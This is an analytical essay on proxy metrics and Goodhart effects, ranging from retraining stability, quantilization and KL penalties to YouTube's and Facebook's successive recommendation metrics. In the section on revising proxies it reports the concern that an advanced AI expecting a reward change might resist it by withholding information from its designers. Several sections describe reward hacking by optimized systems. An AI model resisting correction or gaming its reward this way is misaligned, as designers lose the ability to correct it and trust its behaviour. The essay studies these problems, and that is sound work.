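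Retraining may never settle if people respond abruptly to a model's predictions. Suppose a traffic app predicts whether a road will be jammed. If it predicts a jam, drivers avoid the road and it stays clear. If the app then retrains on data from the clear road, it predicts no jam and everyone drives there. In Perdomo and colleagues' version of this example, the prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

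Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, show a way around this. If the app retrains on its whole history instead of the latest day, its predictions run 0, 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖ and approach ½, the best single prediction. More generally, they prove that an owner who retrains with any of a broad class of standard methods, then picks at random among the resulting models, ends up with a stable mixture however people respond. Finding a single stable model, by contrast, can be impossible or take an impractical amount of computing. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, also avoid relying on a fixed target. They repeatedly adjusted the rewards of a model that writes programs and a model that checks them, and cut hallucinations on programming problems by up to 52 percent.

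Stability only means that the owner has no reason to retrain. In the lending example, the stable model has θ = 0.25, but the model with the smallest average error has θ = 0.33. The second model predicts default rates of 83 and 17 percent, which are too extreme, but by overcharging risky applicants it pushes more of them into default and makes everyone easier to predict. That is hardly an improvement for borrowers. Accuracy is itself a proxy here, and neither model is chosen for how well it serves them.

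*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proves that a stable model can even be the worst one available. The formula in its proof could describe a video site deciding how heavily to promote documentaries. Suppose the site sets a promotion level θ, between 0 and 1, and creators respond by supplying z = 0.75θ documentaries. The site's score is θz − θ²/2, the benefit of promoting the existing documentaries minus the cost of promoting them. For a given supply, the best choice is θ = z, so each retraining cuts promotion by a quarter.

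| Round | Promotion | Score expected from existing supply | Score once creators respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| After many rounds | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each retraining looks like an improvement on the data the site has, but makes things worse once creators respond. With these numbers γ/β is 1, so ε = 0.75 meets the condition for settling, yet the process settles at the worst possible point. Retraining until nothing changes therefore doesn't show that the gap is closing. Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to an echo chamber, where people find their ideas reassuring because they hear them only from each other. They propose estimating how people will respond and choosing the model that does best after the response.

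### Objectives as contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that a reward function resembles a contract. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop. The parties can't foresee everything, writing down what they can foresee costs money, and some of what matters can't be proved in court. Economists therefore treat gaps as normal, and parties often leave a term open on purpose because they expect to know more when they renegotiate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think designers should likewise plan to revise rewards, since misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

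On this view, exploits are expected when designers work with incomplete information, and each one they find teaches them something that was impractical to discover in advance. *What are you optimizing for?* (2021) finds a similar pattern at recommendation platforms, where staff identify an outcome they care about, define a metric for it, and use the metric to adjust what the system recommends. They can replace the metric if it measured the outcome badly, but if the platform was ignoring something important, they need to choose a new outcome.

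The contract literature also includes revisions that a designer looking for a better metric might miss. One is to weaken the reward for whatever is easy to measure. Paying teachers by test scores draws effort away from creative problem-solving, which is harder to test, so a fixed salary can be better than a more precise bonus. Another is to reward a system partly for broad results. A system that tags photos on a social network could also be rewarded for the network's size, advertising revenue and press coverage. An offensive tag would probably hurt all of these, even if nobody had thought to list it as an error.

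The analogy weakens when something goes wrong between revisions. A worker paid only to carry boxes across a room will still walk around a vase in the way, knowing that breaking it would bring blame, a bill or dismissal. Customs and courts fill in what the contract omits. A robot rewarded for moving boxes has no information about these unwritten duties and will knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore suspect that revising rewards won't be enough and that machines will also need some way to consult the norms people use to fill gaps in contracts.

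### Asking people whether the goal was met

Another way to speed up convergence is to stop guessing at the goal from behaviour. Edwin Chen worked on this problem at Facebook, YouTube and Twitter before founding Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings. He recalls in *How Could Facebook Align its ML Systems to Human Values?* that watch time, engagement and replies always went up when the platforms optimized for them, whether or not the products got better.

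Chen's longer article for Surge AI starts from web search. If someone asks when Barack Obama was born, a good search engine shows the answer at the top of the page and the person never clicks. Measured by clicks, that search would be a failure, so Google and Bing pay trained raters to judge whether results are relevant. Chen proposes that Facebook do the same with its stated aim of bringing friends and family closer. Raters would score each post from 1 to 5 on how much closer it made them feel, where 1 means they want to unfriend the person who posted it and 5 means they want to phone them. If the aim turned out to be too narrow, Facebook could add questions, such as whether a post made people smile or taught them something.

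Human ratings can capture what a proxy leaves out. An angry comment and an affectionate one both count as engagement, but a rater can tell them apart. In a trial, 100 raters scored posts from their own Facebook feeds, and the average was 0.47 on a scale from −2 to +2. The trial shows that collecting such ratings is practical. It didn't compare two ways of ranking the feed, so it can't show that optimizing for the ratings would bring people closer.

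Ratings also have weaknesses. Chen prefers trained raters to ordinary users partly because the users who answer surveys are unusual, and reports that survey satisfaction sometimes rose after engineers deliberately made a recommendation system worse. Trained raters avoid some of that bias, but they may not resemble the platform's users. Chen also wants to use the ratings to track the company's progress, decide which algorithm to launch, and train the algorithm. Once the algorithm trains on the ratings, they are no longer a held-out measure, so a company that did this would need another check, such as asking people months later whether they had kept in touch.

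### Whether designers can meet the conditions

Sceptics accept the theorems but object that their conditions are hard to meet. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the designers see the whole state of the world at every review, including hard-to-measure attributes such as community well-being.

Defenders can fairly reply that rough measurements are often enough. If the content site's designers overestimate diversity and well-being by one unit each, they will switch proxies late, when A and B are at about 5.5 and C and D are at about 4.5, but utility will still be 19.9. If they overestimate by four units, they will switch when utility is 18.3. They will wait until utility is back at 16 only if they miss the decline entirely and believe that C and D are still at 7. A designer needs to notice roughly when a neglected attribute has become scarce, which is much easier than measuring it exactly.

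But designers who notice a loss of well-being can reverse it only by including well-being in a proxy, because an efficient system never raises an attribute that it isn't rewarded for. If they have no usable measure of well-being, they can stop the decline but can't undo it, so each late review leaves well-being permanently lower. The convergence argument therefore works better for losses that designers discover late but can then measure than for losses they can recognize but never score.

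A more capable system works faster, so it can do more between reviews, and *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) adds that it can also exploit subtler gaps in a proxy. Designers would then have to review more often and look for failures that are harder to see. They can slow the system down or limit its side effects, but either choice puts them at a disadvantage if competitors do neither.

Finally, the designers must remain free to change the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the system won't interfere. A party who benefits from an existing contract usually has to be paid to accept a new one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that an advanced AI system that expected a change to its reward might similarly try to prevent it, for example by withholding information that would show its designers why the change was needed. A system that is uncertain about what its designers want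 might accept their corrections instead, but the results supporting this are mainly theoretical.

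## The view that the maximizing, or the owner's aim, is at fault

The arguments for relocation and for convergence both focus on which proxy a designer chooses. Some people think this choice matters less than how hard the system maximizes the proxy. On their view, a system can safely pursue most reasonable proxies gently, but hardly any without limit. Others blame the owner's aim. If a company judges every metric by revenue or return visits, each new metric will serve that aim, whatever users think of the result.

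### Picking a good option instead of the best one

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilization as an alternative to maximizing. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the system starts from a trusted source of options, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take each one. It ranks these options by proxy score and picks one at random from the top few percent.

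An example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) can illustrate this method. Before training, a chatbot gives a good reply 49 percent of the time, a mediocre one 49 percent of the time, and a "hack" 2 percent of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model's scores also depend on an irrelevant feature that is strong in the hack, so they are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. A maximizer always gives the hack. The table shows what a quantilizer would do.

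| Picks at random from | Chance of the hack | Average proxy score | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All replies | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Top 50% | 4% | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Top 10% | 20% | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Top 5% | 40% | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Top 2% or less | 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Picking from the top half gets nearly all the benefit of the good reply, but picking from the top 5 percent is worse than not optimizing at all. A designer who sees only the proxy score cannot notice this.

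Quantilization does guarantee a limit on expected harm. A system that picks from the top 10 percent can't make any option more than ten times as likely as the trusted source does, so its expected harm is at most ten times as high. For the top 1 percent, the limit is a hundred times. Taylor proved that no other strategy within such a limit does better. The guarantee is valuable if the trusted source causes a disaster once in a billion choices, but not if it does so once in fifty, as the chatbot does with its hack. The limits also multiply when the system makes several separate choices. After six choices from the top 10 percent, a particular sequence of actions can be up to a million times as likely as it was under the trusted source. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

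In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed proxies. In one, a hopping robot was rewarded for leaning forward, and a maximizer leaned until it fell over. In another, a maximizer playing pinball trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it kept scoring. Quantilizers that learned from human demonstrations beat the maximizers on all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation of the demonstrations only on the hopping task and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. Taylor's guarantee requires that the proxy never underrate an action by more than a fixed amount. Only pinball, one of the two tasks where imitation did better, met that condition.

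### Knowing when to stop

Designers can also let a maximizer run and stop it partway. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues studied this in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), using small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent has to cross. They paired true rewards with proxies that differed from them by varying amounts. In 19.3 percent of their experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell as optimization pressure increased.

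Their explanation is geometric. A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation, which makes it a point in space, and all the possible policies together fill a solid with flat faces. Training moves the policy in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. When the policy reaches a face, it has to turn and slide along it in whatever direction still raises the proxy, and each turn can take it away from the true reward.

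This gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose the directions in which the proxy and the true reward increase fastest are at most 30 degrees apart. Then no move within 60 degrees of the proxy's direction can lower the true reward. A move at exactly 60 degrees raises the proxy at half the maximum rate, so the designers should stop once the proxy's gain per unit of movement drops below half of its maximum. More generally, if the two directions are at most θ apart, the threshold is sin θ times the maximum.

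When the designers of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's content site reward only revenue and engagement quality, the angle is 45 degrees and the rule stops the system exactly where utility peaks. So designers can find the peak from the proxy's slope, even though they can't find it from the proxy's level. However, they need to know how far the site has moved in total, including changes in diversity and well-being, and they need a sound estimate of the angle. If they thought it was only 5 degrees, they would stop the system at a utility of 15.3, below the 16 they started with.

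In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule prevented every fall in the true reward, but it also gave up between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses this much reward because it stops training as soon as continuing might reduce the reward under any goal consistent with the angle, even though more training would still increase it under most such goals. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a fall is essential. They also suggest that designers could treat the stopping point as a signal to collect more information about the goal and refine the proxy. Early stopping would then be part of repeatedly replacing the proxy instead of an alternative to it.

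### Staying close to a trusted policy

The KL penalty that most chatbot developers already use has much the same effect as quantilizing. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates the effect when a reply's reward is its percentile among the starting policy's replies. With a penalty weight β of 0.1, only the top 23 percent of replies become more likely. That share falls to 5 percent at a β of 0.01 and 1 percent at 0.001.

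Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) explain in *Correlated Proxies* why staying close to ordinary behaviour should help. Designers usually pick a proxy that tracks the goal under that behaviour, as average speed does among human drivers. Self-driving cars can break that link by blocking highway ramps, but human drivers almost never do that, so a policy that stays close to human driving won't either.

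They turn this into a guarantee. If r is the correlation between proxy and goal under the starting policy, then

improvement in goal ≥ (1/r) × (improvement in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both improvements are in standard deviations. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is one less than the average, over everything the new policy does, of how many times likelier it has made each piece of behaviour. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy improves by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the goal must improve by at least half a standard deviation. If χ² is 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the goal may have got worse.

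KL divergence penalizes large increases in probability less because it uses the logarithm of the same ratio. If a policy makes a nonsensical reply a thousand times more likely, the reply contributes 999 to the chi-squared average but only 6.9 to the KL average. Developers also usually compare the two policies' actions instead of the situations those actions lead to. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single reply, but not for an agent that acts over many steps. If a controller gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin each time, its actions look almost unchanged, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

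The table gives trained policies' scores on the goal in four of Laidlaw and colleagues' tests. Higher scores are better, and the traffic and insulin scores are in thousands. For the chatbot, a larger reward model stood in for the goal.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
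| Proxy with a KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Proxy with a chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| True goal | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested |

The same proxies that did great damage without a penalty became useful with one, which is good evidence that the maximizing is at fault. With the chi-squared penalty, however, the policy achieved about 85 percent of the possible improvement in the traffic and insulin tests but only 11 percent in the pandemic test, where the proxy left out the political cost of some decisions. These results are also for whichever penalty strength served the goal best, and a designer who can't measure the goal would have to guess that strength.

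### Errors too extreme or too ordinary for a limit to stop

A KL penalty discourages unusual behaviour, but sometimes not strongly enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that it can fail when the proxy's errors have heavy tails, meaning that the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t.

Suppose that, for any large t, a reward model overrates one in t² of the starting policy's replies by more than t points. It then overrates one reply in a million by more than 1,000 points. If training makes such replies appear once in a thousand times, the average score rises by at least 1 point at a KL divergence of only 0.006. The policy could gain the same point at a KL divergence of about 0.00001 by giving replies overrated by more than a million points once in a million times. If the errors instead followed a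 normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, giving replies overrated by more than 1,000 points once in a thousand times would require a KL divergence of about 500.

A policy like this can reach any average score while behaving almost exactly as it did before training, so users gain nothing. Keeping only the highest-scoring replies doesn't help either when extreme errors are far more common than extreme values of the goal. But if the errors have light tails and are independent of the goal, weakening the KL penalty raises the goal's value without limit.

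Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, found scores that looked light-tailed, and then searched for extreme replies. A policy that used the best one in 1 percent of its replies would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain less than 0.03 points, so this exploit wasn't worthwhile. They warn that future reward models could have heavier tails, and note that capping the reward prevents the problem. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that replacing KL divergence with a related measure, Rényi divergence, also stops the score from growing without limit for one class of heavy tails.

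Limiting the optimizer doesn't help much if the proxy is wrong about ordinary behaviour. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two proxies for the same goal, which scores 0.31 before training. One proxy overrates bad replies that are initially rare. A flexible optimizer raises the goal score to 0.67, but under more pressure the score falls to 0.40, while a more limited optimizer ends at 0.60. The other proxy's error lies close to the starting policy, and there the limited optimizer raises the proxy score to 0.87 while the goal score drops to 0.04. People who blame the maximizing are therefore right about errors that only unusual behaviour exposes, but other errors require a better proxy.

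### When the metric serves its owner

On this view, what users call misalignment is the system doing what its owner wants. A platform's metric stands in for both the company's goal and its users', and replacing the metric can serve one goal better without serving the other. A company that sells advertising by the minute could call the switch from clicks to total minutes a success, even if it promoted padded serials that few viewers were glad they watched. The company could also adopt a survey without changing its aim, as when Meta chose a survey question because it predicted return visits.

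*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models how much users could lose this way. A platform shows each user two items at a time. Most users prefer popular items, but a few love a niche type. To maximize engagement, the platform should show only popular items, because users choose one of them about 84 percent of the time and a choice counts the same however much they enjoy it. A patient platform could instead start by showing one item of each type to learn who likes what. This would raise users' total benefit by 53 percent, but an owner who cared only about engagement would refuse because it would reduce engagement by 0.12 percent.

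The model assumes that the rarer niche fans are, the more each enjoys the niche items, so nearly all of the 53 percent gain goes to a tiny minority. Besbes and colleagues also treat users' benefit as long-term revenue. If they are right, a company that wants to make money for many years has reason to accept the trade, and a company that refuses it is at fault for being impatient, not for wanting revenue.

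Platforms reply that users who return are being served. People can leave a free app at any time, and what they do may be better evidence of what they want than what they tell a pollster. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, reports that Meta and other companies have repeatedly said that users claim to prefer feeds without an algorithm but engage less with them. Hutchinson points out that less engagement is bad for the companies but might be good for everyone else. People also return out of habit, or because their friends are there, so return visits alone can't settle the dispute.

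YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* gives some support to each side. Americans preferred chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46 to 26 percent, but the heaviest users preferred the algorithm by 44 to 38 percent. Algorithms may serve these people best, or may have made them heavy users. Either way, a platform that judges its feed by total engagement gives the most weight to the people who like the algorithm most.

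### Giving the choice to users

If the owner's aim is the problem, a better metric won't solve it while the owner chooses the metric. Critics therefore propose taking that choice away from the owner, either by making a chronological feed the default or by letting users decide how a platform ranks their posts. Australia's government took up user choice in September 2026. Its communications minister, Anika Wells, said "it should be their choice, not big tech's choice", according to a transcript published by the Department of Infrastructure.

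Australia's Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on November 25, 2026. Under its My Feed, My Way provisions, users will choose between personalized recommendations and a feed of accounts they follow, and the app must keep opening on the feed they choose. According to GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026), this choice determines whose posts appear but not their order, so the law doesn't require a chronological feed. Detailed rules are still to come.

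Some campaigners and the Greens, a minor party, wanted the law to go further and require platforms to get explicit consent before showing anyone an algorithmic feed, according to Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law*. The government settled on what it called a "neutral choice", Secomb reports in *Anika Wells’ social media algorithm laws questioned*. The difference matters because many people never change a default.

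Letting users choose their feed limits the owner's control but doesn't remove the problem of proxies. A chronological feed ranks posts by recency, which rewards accounts for posting often. The company still designs the recommendations for users who keep them.

The Act's penalties address the owner's aim more directly. Platforms must assess their risks every year and reduce foreseeable harm. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026) reports that fines can reach 5 percent of a company's global revenue. A company that cares only about money now has a reason to reduce some harms to users. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called the law a "blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election.

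### Four questions that divide the views

Whether replacing a proxy works depends on facts that people can check, at least in part.

If repeatedly replacing the metric converges, the gap on a held-out measure should shrink with each replacement. If the owner's aim is at fault, the gap may shrink on a measure of what the company wants but stay just as wide on a measure of what users want. The held-out measure therefore has to be one that users would recognize as their own goal.

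The loss may move to something unmeasured, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems predict for any incomplete proxy that stays in place too long. Checking this requires looking at things that neither the old proxy nor the new one includes, and people who expect convergence could be mistaken simply because nobody looked.

Replacing a proxy metric often and accurately can keep the gap between the metric and the intended goal small while a system's abilities stay the same. People who blame the maximizing expect these corrections to fall behind as systems grow stronger, unless designers also limit how hard those systems optimize.

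Designers who can't see that a proxy has failed won't know that they need to replace it, or when to stop looking for replacements. People who blame the owner's aim would add that a company may see the failure and not consider it one.

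## Video recommendations: did each new metric narrow the gap?

YouTube has revised its recommendations repeatedly since 2012 and has usually explained why, so it is the longest documented case of replacing one metric after another. Facebook's record is shorter, but its owner, Meta, has published controlled tests of rankings trained on survey answers.

### From clicks to watch time

Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* follows Cristos Goodrow, an engineering director who took charge of YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011. His team set a machine-learning algorithm to maximize clicks, and view counts soared. Then the team noticed that viewers often hopped between videos instead of finishing them. Someone looking for footage of a fight might click on a picture of a punch and find a man in his living room talking about the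 fight. The algorithm counted each such click as a success.

YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) compared recommending videos by clicks to suggesting a television show because many people had briefly flipped to its channel. Starting the following week, time watched would matter most, though clicks would still count. Business Insider dates the switch to March 15, 2012, when daily views fell by about 20 percent. YouTube extended the change to search results in October.

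Some accounts wrongly date the move to watch time to 2016, probably because they confuse it with a later change. A YouTube spokeswoman told Bergen and Shaw (*YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'*, 2019) that the company changed its recommendation algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction".

The switch to watch time ended the exploit it was aimed at. Most videos with misleading thumbnails and titles began to disappear, according to Businessworld. Goodrow recalled a phone call from someone who had quit a job to make misleading videos and could no longer pay the mortgage. By May, average watch time had risen to four minutes, from one minute a year earlier, but YouTube was now optimizing for it. The number of visitors is a better check because the ranking didn't target it directly. It held steady while views fell by a fifth, so viewers apparently didn't value the lost clicks much. The steady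 number of visitors doesn't show that viewers were more satisfied with their visits.

Watch time was flawed too, because people could spend hours on videos and regret it. Jim McFadden, a software engineer at YouTube, worried that too many viewers thought their nightly hours of sports highlights, comedy clips and makeup tutorials were a waste, Arab News reported in November 2017. Critics inside and outside the company also told Bergen and Shaw that the focus on watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos.

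The metric was not the only cause. In 2015, YouTube noticed sensational tabloid videos on people's homepages and demoted them. In a 2021 account of its recommendations, YouTube reported that demoting such videos raised total watch time by 0.5 percent over two and a half months, compared with leaving them alone. If the algorithm had been maximizing total watch time, restricting its choices couldn't have raised it. The algorithm may have counted the minutes people spent on tabloid videos but not the viewing lost when those videos put people off. Better predictions of watch time could have fixed that without a new metric.

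### Asking viewers what they thought

McFadden got the idea of measuring satisfaction after watching some especially good videos, including a commencement speech by the novelist David Foster Wallace, and realizing that "there's nothing really in our data about how much I like this". In January 2017, YouTube began using a continuous survey of nearly 10 percent of users to predict which videos people would rank among the best they had recently watched. One version listed a video from the past week and offered five answers, from "one of the best" to "one of the worst". YouTube also gave less weight to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, because people press them for different reasons.

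By 2021, YouTube was calculating what it called "valued watchtime". Viewers rate videos from one to five stars in a survey, and only time spent on videos with four or five stars counts. If a viewer watches for 40 minutes and gives three stars, none of that time counts, although all of it would count as ordinary watch time. Most people never fill out a survey, so a model predicts the ratings they would have given.

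YouTube keeps some survey answers out of the model's training data and uses them to test its predictions. The test can show that the model predicts four stars for videos that people give two, but because it treats people's ratings as correct, it can't show when they give five stars to videos that are bad for them or for others.

YouTube's executives knew about that problem from the start. If a viewer called a video claiming the moon landing was faked one of the week's best, the system would recommend it and similar videos more widely. Goodrow wished the satisfaction measure pushed such videos down, but said "people will report satisfaction on quite a variety of things". Guillaume Chaslot, a former engineer on the recommendations team, said, "Users are not asking YouTube to optimize for truth."

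Whether this counts as an exploit depends on YouTube's goal. If YouTube wants satisfied viewers, a hoax video that satisfies them is a success. If it also wants viewers to be well informed, the survey measures only part of its goal, and asking more people the same question won't fix that.

Ratings can also mislead even when the only goal is satisfaction. Loyal fans tend to rate their favourite stars' videos highly, whatever the stars upload. Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher, pointed Bergen and Shaw to Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy. Its five latest videos at the time had more than 30 likes for every dislike. Other viewers organize campaigns to dislike videos and give negative survey answers. In December 2018, a great many people disliked YouTube's year-in-review video because they objected to how the company treated creators.

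Viewers also complained about repetition. In a January 2019 post, YouTube acknowledged that watching one snickerdoodle recipe could bring endless cookie videos, and it began drawing recommendations from a wider range of topics. In the same post, YouTube mentioned making hundreds of changes to recommendations in the previous year alone.

We can't tell from this whether surveys narrowed the gap, because YouTube hasn't published a comparison of satisfaction before and after it began using them. It also never publicly tested surveys as a replacement for watch time. Maximizing viewing time was still its chief goal in 2017, according to Arab News, and clicks and watch time remained important in early 2025, according to Search Engine Journal. YouTube now lists satisfaction surveys as one of eight signals; the others include watch history, searches, subscriptions, likes and dislikes. *Recommending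 What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) describes a Google system for a large video site that also ranks by several competing objectives.

Keeping the old signals makes a single exploit less effective, since a misleading thumbnail that attracts clicks may lower the video's survey score. But the clicks still count in the video's favor, so old exploits keep some of their value.

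### Quality and responsibility

Bergen and Shaw reported in April 2019 that YouTube had introduced two more internal metrics over the previous two years. One was the total time people spent on the site, including time reading and writing comments. The other was "quality watch time", which was supposed to identify videos that did something more constructive than keep people on their phones. After a series of scandals, YouTube wanted to reward videos that advertisers and the public found more acceptable. According to people familiar with the plans, the new metrics also influenced search results, advertising and creators' pay.

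YouTube declined to comment on the metrics and hadn't settled how to define quality. It has published no results for quality watch time, so nobody outside the company can judge that metric. Much better evidence exists about a related change that YouTube announced in January 2019. It began recommending fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways, such as those promoting miracle cures or claiming the earth is flat.

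Trained evaluators, not viewers, make the judgements behind this change. YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* explains that each video they assess gets up to nine opinions, and that doctors assess claims about medical treatments. YouTube trains models on these opinions, then uses them to score hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day. If a model classifies a video as borderline, the system demotes it, even if viewers say they love it.

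By December 2019, after more than 30 changes, Americans were spending 70 percent less time on borderline videos that YouTube had recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. The figure compares four weeks in September and October with the start of the year. YouTube doesn't explain how it identified these videos. If it used the same models that decided which videos to demote, the count would also leave out any video those models missed.

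Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020), in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, measured the change from outside YouTube. They collected the recommendations that followed the latest video on each of more than a thousand popular news and information channels, every day from October 2018 to February 2020. They trained their own program to recognize conspiracy videos from titles, transcripts and comments. A manual check found that 78 percent of the videos it flagged were conspiratorial, and that it flagged 86 percent of the conspiratorial videos. YouTube wasn't optimizing against this program, so it comes close to a held-out measure of how much YouTube recommended conspiracy videos, which are one kind of harm.

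Conspiracy videos fell from almost 10 percent of the recommendations at their peak in late 2018 to 3 percent at their lowest in June 2019, which is close to the fall YouTube reported. But when Faddoul and colleagues gave more weight to recommendations attached to popular videos, because more people see them, the share rose steadily again after May 2019. By early 2020, this weighted share was only 40 percent below its level when YouTube announced the change.

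Among the remaining videos, Faddoul and colleagues rarely found the three topics YouTube had named in its announcement: a flat earth, miracle cures and the September 11 attacks. Alternative science and history, such as aliens building the pyramids, accounted for 52 percent of the conspiratorial recommendations. Prophecies and online cults made up 19 percent, and political conspiracies such as QAnon 13 percent. Faddoul and colleagues suspect that well-publicized topics got closer scrutiny.

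People who expect relocation would predict that named failures stop and similar ones continue, as happened here. But they would also expect the total loss to stay about the same, and it was still well down after a year. The study began during a boom in conspiracy videos, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. It also covered only recommendations to visitors who weren't signed in, and people with a history of watching conspiracy videos may have been recommended many more.

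YouTube's 70 percent figure leaves out subscribers, and by 2021 most views of borderline videos came from sources other than recommendations to non-subscribers. A commentary in Tech Policy Press argues that YouTube may have taken such videos out of mainstream circulation while still promoting them to a receptive audience and earning money from them. YouTube replies that many advertisers avoid borderline videos, so each view costs it revenue. Even if YouTube is right about revenue, the demotion can protect people who had no interest in conspiracy videos while doing nothing for those who already follow the channels.

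### Mass-produced AI videos

The latest exploit relies on videos having become cheap to make. By August 2025, critics were complaining about "AI slop", repetitive short videos made quickly with generative AI. Michigan Public described a channel with dozens of videos about an animated kitten. In one, the kitten asks to swim in a pool of slime, its muscular father turns out to be stuck in the slime, and the video ends.

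Kapwing, a video-editing company, examined 15,000 trending YouTube channels and found 278 that published only low-quality AI-generated videos, Search Engine Journal reported. As of October 2025, those channels had 63 billion views and an estimated $117 million a year in advertising revenue. About one in five of the short videos that YouTube recommended to new users were low-quality AI-generated videos. YouTube has no data yet on what new users like, so regular viewers may see far fewer of these videos.

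YouTube was already using satisfaction surveys when these channels grew. Perhaps viewers rated the videos well, or the model overestimated their ratings, or clicks and watch time outweighed poor ratings. Each would need a different fix, and YouTube hasn't published the ratings that would show which of these happened.

In March 2026, YouTube began asking viewers "Does this feel like AI slop?", on a scale from "not at all" to "extremely", according to Daily Dot's *YouTube's new prompt asking "does this feel like AI slop?" raises questions* (2026). This adds information that stars don't provide, but it measures an impression, so viewers might pass a polished AI video and flag a person's crude animation. In June, Constantin reported in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (2026) that YouTube had terminated 16 channels with 4.7 billion views, and that creators who never show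 their faces in their videos also felt penalized by the crackdown.

In August, YouTube announced a change to how it counts views, which some creators feared would bring more slop (Mendez, 2026, *YouTubers worry that a new policy will lead to more AI slop*). In October, the company changed its recommendations for short videos to favour originality (Romero, 2026, *YouTube says Shorts recommendations won't surface unoriginal content*). Meta and X had recently made similar changes (MediaPost, 2026, *YouTube Alters 'Shorts' Algorithm For Originality*). It is too early to know how short-video creators will respond.

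### How Facebook scores every video from a few answers

Facebook shows a one-question survey in a random share of viewing sessions: "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Users answer on a scale from 1 to 5. In January 2026, Meta reported that, judged against these answers, the rules it had previously used to guess people's interests in Reels, Facebook's short videos, had a precision of 48.3 percent. This means that when the rules identified a video as a match, users agreed less than half the time.

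Meta gets thousands of survey answers a day, far too few to cover every combination of user and video. It therefore uses a small model, called the User True Interest Survey (UTIS) model, to estimate the probability that a user would call a video a good match. The inputs are the main ranking model's predictions of actions such as liking or sharing, which are already available for any user and any video. The UTIS model has to learn only how predicted behaviour relates to survey answers, and a modest number of answers can be enough for that.

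As an invented example, suppose the small model has learned to calculate a score s = −1 + 2 × (chance of finishing) + 5 × (chance of sharing) − 10 × (chance of pressing "not interested"), and to convert s into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−s).

| Video | Chance of finishing | Chance of sharing | Chance of "not interested" | Estimated chance of a good match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prank clip | 70% | 2% | 10% | 38% |
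| Guitar lesson | 50% | 15% | 1% | 66% |

The guitar lesson scores higher even though the user is less likely to finish it, and neither video needs its own survey responses. Meta's ranking modestly boosts videos that users will probably call a good match and demotes those they probably won't. It uses this estimate alongside its older inputs.

This design also limits what the survey can correct. If two videos have the same predicted clicks, likes and shares, the small model can tell them apart only by its other inputs, which include features Meta added to describe the videos and the users' behaviour. To the extent that the model relies on predicted engagement, the survey only informs how it weights those predictions, and a video that people share without enjoying could still score well.

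The new model found 66.1 percent of the videos that users considered good matches, up from 45.4 percent. Its precision was 63.2 percent, so more than a third of the videos it picked out were still poor matches according to users. A sizeable gap therefore remains between the model's predictions and users' survey answers, in addition to any gap between those answers and the goal.

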